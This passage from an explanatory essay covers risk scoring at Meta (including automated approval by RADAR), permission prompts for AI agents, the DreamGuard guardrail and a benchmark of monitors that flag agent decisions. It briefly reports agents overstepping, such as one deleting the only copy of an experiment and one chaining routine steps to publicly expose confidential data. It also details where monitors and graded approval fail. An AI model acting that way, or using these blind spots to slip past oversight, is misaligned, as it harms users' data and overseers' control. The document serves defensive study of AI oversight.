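In the winter of 2023, Meta used its score to hold back 16% of changes instead of freezing them all, according to Mockus and colleagues. Engineers released 42% more changes than in the previous winter, with 52% fewer outages, so outages per change fell by about two thirds. There was no comparison group, so some of the drop may have had other causes.

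More than a third of the changes held back because of their score went ahead anyway after their authors gave a reason. The proportion was similar during a three-day freeze that July, and no outages followed. These exceptions resemble NASA's waivers. A low outage rate over a few days is weak evidence that the reasons were good.

The score also covers only part of the risk. Meta (2025) says that code changes cause the most outages, but that configuration changes are another large source. Its models for ranking those were at an earlier stage.

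By 2026 Meta was also using the score to decide which changes could skip human review. AI tools had greatly increased the amount of code, and reviewers were falling behind. In one year, the average change by a person doubled in size and the number of changes per developer rose by half. Adams and colleagues describe RADAR, a system that approves some changes automatically.

Most changes have to pass several checks. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as code subject to financial reporting law. By default, a change's risk score must also place it among the safest 5% if a person wrote it, or in the safest half if it came from a trusted automated source. A language model then reads the change and approves it only if it finds no sign of risk and rates its own confidence at least 8 out of 10.

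RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them a third as often. This is good evidence that RADAR selects safe changes, but weaker evidence that skipping human review is harmless, because the selected changes would probably have caused few incidents under any review. In the 2023 data, the safer half of changes caused outages at about an eighth of the rate of the riskier half. Adams and colleagues say in an ambiguous footnote that experts examined the incidents, apparently to establish that human reviewers would not have caught them. Meta could test whether skipping human review is harmless by sending a random sample of approved changes to human reviewers.

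RADAR also ranks sources by their record. Meta's AI coding tool works from sets of instructions called runbooks. A runbook's changes can skip review only if it has caused no incidents in the past 60 days. This test is demanding only for runbooks that make many changes. At the 2023 outage rate, it would take about 1,800 changes without an outage to establish with 95% confidence that a runbook is safer than average. Adams and colleagues say that Meta requires a minimum number of changes, but they don't state the number.

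### Extra review for the riskiest changes

*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a randomised trial at Meta of 15,794 code changes ranked in the riskiest 5%. The trial assigned half of them to a new procedure, in which the system added an experienced reviewer and warned the author if they tried to release the change without dealing with the risk. Authors could override the warning by giving a reason.

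| Outcome | Change under the new procedure |
|---|---|
| Changes that authors abandoned | +13% |
| Final versions scoring below the high-risk threshold | +10% |
| Comments from reviewers | +6% |
| Time reviewers spent reading | +1% |
| Time from submission to release | +0.5% |

The procedure clearly changed how people behaved and took little extra time. Paraspatki and colleagues didn't report outages, so we don't know whether it prevented any. The trial was probably too small to tell anyway. At the 2023 rates, each half would have had about 70 outages, enough to detect a fall of about 40% but not one of 10%. A lower score also may not mean lower risk, because authors can see the threshold and may aim to stay below it, like the officials who valued contracts.

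Engineers complained that the added reviewer often didn't know the code well. Paraspatki and colleagues developed a better way to choose that reviewer and tested it on another 5,372 changes. The chosen reviewers made 10% more comments. A reviewer who knows the code should find more in an hour, although in search theory a unit of effort is equally effective whoever supplies it.

### Permission prompts for AI agents

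An AI agent can also show the user a *permission prompt* before it carries out an action, then wait for the user to allow or refuse the action. Developers can sort actions into classes so that only some need a prompt. A simple set of rules might look like this.

| Class of action | Example | Can the user undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Open a file in the project | Nothing to undo | Allow |
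| Local change | Edit code that has a saved earlier version | Yes | Allow and record |
| Outside effect | Send an email or publish a file | Rarely in full | Ask |
| Destruction | Delete data that has no backup | No | Ask or forbid |

These rules rely mostly on reversibility. If users can easily undo an action, they can safely check it afterwards, as in Christiano's low-stakes settings. But users can't always tell from a command's name whether its effect is reversible. Deleting a directory is harmless if a backup exists, but the agent that cleared one to free disk space destroyed the only copy of an experiment.

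Developers can sometimes make an action reversible instead of asking a person about it. At Meta, developers can clear a high-risk warning by adding a switch that turns the new code off. The code may still have a flaw, but the flaw will do less harm.

The argument for graded approval is that people can't pay close attention to every action. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions per task, five of which are hard to undo, and one task in 100 includes a harmful action among those five. If the agent asks for approval of every action, the user answers 10,000 prompts for each harmful one. If it asks only about the five, the user answers 500 and can spend 20 times as long on each without spending more time overall.

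Fewer prompts should also reduce *prompt fatigue*, the tendency to approve requests without reading them. In the visual search experiments, when targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one. A user who has approved thousands of harmless commands may likewise need a very obvious reason to refuse one.

Graded approval fails when a harmful action belongs to a class that doesn't need a prompt, or when the user sees the prompt without the history that makes the action dangerous. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link to the folder. Each action looks routine, but together they expose confidential data. A prompt about the link would help only if the user knew what was in the folder.

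### Guardrails that forecast harm

A *guardrail* is software that checks an agent's actions while the agent works. Lin and colleagues built DreamGuard, a guardrail designed to detect danger that develops over several steps. It keeps a compact numerical summary of the run so far, predicts how the proposed action would change that summary, and calculates two scores. One estimates whether the action is itself harmful, and the other whether the run is heading towards harm.

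To train the second score, Lin and colleagues labelled the steps before the first harmful action in each unsafe run. If k is the number of steps remaining before that action, the label is

e^(−(k − 1)/ρ)

up to a maximum distance, beyond which it is zero. The constant ρ controls how quickly the label fades. If ρ is 2, the step just before the harmful action gets a label of 1, the one before that gets 0.61, and the one before that gets 0.37.

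DreamGuard combines the scores so that a high value on either can stop the agent. The researchers recorded the highest combined score in each of a set of safe runs, then set the threshold so that only a small fraction of those runs exceeded it. This limits false alarms per run rather than per action, which matters because a long run has many actions that could trigger a false alarm. The limit holds only if later runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

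Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard and set its thresholds on one benchmark, SafetyDrift, and then applied it unchanged to three others.

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs interrupted | Safe runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift, new runs | 96% | 4% |
| ASSE-Security | 77% | 10% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74% | 14% |
| AgentDojo | 77% | 29% |

The SafetyDrift result is less certain than it looks. All the rates in the first row, and those for other guardrails on the same benchmark, are multiples of 1/27, which suggests the test had only about 27 unsafe runs. If DreamGuard interrupted 26 of 27, its true rate could be as low as 81%. The other rows better indicate how it would do on unfamiliar work, and in those tests it let about a quarter of the unsafe runs continue.

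The middle column counts interruptions even after harm has begun. DreamGuard intervened before the first harmful action in 96% of unsafe SafetyDrift runs, an average of 3.6 steps ahead, but in only 35% of unsafe ASSE-Security runs. Harm in ASSE-Security usually comes from a single action, so there is less to forecast, and blocking that action still prevents the harm. The forecasting score still helped on that benchmark. Without it, early interventions fell to 26% and false alarms rose from 10% to 25%.

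In a live test with an agent based on GPT-5.1, DreamGuard had a safety rate of 73%, while the agent kept 90% of its usefulness on harmless tasks. That was the best combination among the guardrails tested. Each DreamGuard check took about 0.025 seconds. Another guardrail, which uses a language model to reason about each action, took about six seconds per check, adding ten minutes to a run of 100 actions.

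False alarms limit how much reviewing a guardrail can save the user. Suppose one run in 100 is unsafe and DreamGuard performs as it did on ASSE-Security. In 1,000 runs, it would interrupt about eight of the ten unsafe ones and 97 safe ones, so only one interruption in 14 would be justified. If one run in 1,000 were unsafe, only about one interruption in 130 would be justified. The person judging those interruptions would still be looking for rare targets, though among far fewer prompts. Lin and colleagues suggest resetting the thresholds for each new setting, which could reduce false alarms but might also let more unsafe runs through.

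### Finding the decisions a user would question

Approval rules apply to actions, but a user may care more about a choice that no single action makes obvious. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark of such choices in software work. An AI model acts as a monitor and has to find the decisions that the user should check. There are 100 examples of each of three kinds:

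- **Missing requirements.** The researchers deleted 484 requirements from task descriptions. The monitor has to notice what the program does that the description no longer settles, such as how to score unanswered questions.
- **Silent changes.** They made 500 changes to working programs that contradicted the documentation but passed every existing test. One program was supposed to count only exact matches as correct, and the altered version also accepted answers with a similar meaning.
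- **Real sessions.** They searched records of people working with coding agents for messages in which the user objected to something the agent had done. They traced each objection to the decision behind it and gave the monitor only what came before the objection. In one session, the agent's cleanup risked deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep.

An AI model drafted the labels for the 100 real sessions, and people corrected them, rewording every description and changing the supporting evidence in 36 sessions. Two human reviewers then agreed on 93 sessions, a much higher rate of agreement than among the experts who looked for decisive errors in failed runs. The reviewers' task was easier because Sun and colleagues kept only sessions with a single qualifying decision. Starting from objections also excludes decisions that users never noticed, which are the ones they most need a monitor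 to catch.

Sun and colleagues tested eight models with and without a tool that organises the evidence. The tool groups each request with the agent's actions and replies, or each piece of code with its conditions and results, and links related groups. The table gives the best score any model achieved, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the monitor had to do | Original material | Organised evidence |
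|---|---|---|
| Identify missing requirements | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Locate silent changes in the code | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Describe the decision the user objected to | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Cite at least one correct piece of evidence for it | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Even with organised evidence, the best monitors did only moderately well on the real sessions. None of the eight was among the strongest models of late 2026, and the researchers ran them with reasoning off or low, so better results are probably already possible.

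For three of the models, the average chance of citing correct evidence from the original material fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. Long records seem to make it harder to find questionable decisions, as well as to explain failures. Organising the evidence added 11 percentage points in the longest sessions, less than half of the 25-point drop.

To see whether the evidence helps in practice, Sun and colleagues added the tool to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks based on documented problems. Codex told the user about the main problem in all five tasks with the tool and in none without it. In one task, Codex used the tool to find that test data had leaked into training, and it rejected the apparent improvement. These results show that Codex can report such problems, but five chosen examples can't show how often users would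 act on the reports or how many needless questions they would have to answer.

### When the risky choice comes earlier

The main objection to ranking actions by visible risk is that an earlier choice may already have determined the outcome. In the failed software repairs, most decisive steps only read files. The silent changes in the benchmark by Sun and colleagues raise the same problem. An edit to a scoring rule is local and easy to undo, so the rules in the table above would allow it without a prompt. But the edit does harm later, when somebody relies on the scores.

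This objection is strongest when the harm is a wrong result. When the harm is an email, a payment or a deletion, a person can still stop it at the last step, even if the agent went wrong fifty steps earlier. A prompt at that step is worth having, provided it explains the reason for the action. A wrong result may have no such step, and adding more classes of action to the list would mostly add prompts.

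Sun and colleagues' modified version of Codex instead reviews the work at chosen moments. It looks for unsettled choices in the plan and departures from the plan during the work, and checks whether the evidence supports the conclusions. A user might then answer one set of questions at the start and another at the end, however many actions come between. Longer tasks may still produce more departures, and the final check has to cover a longer record, the kind on which the monitors did worst.
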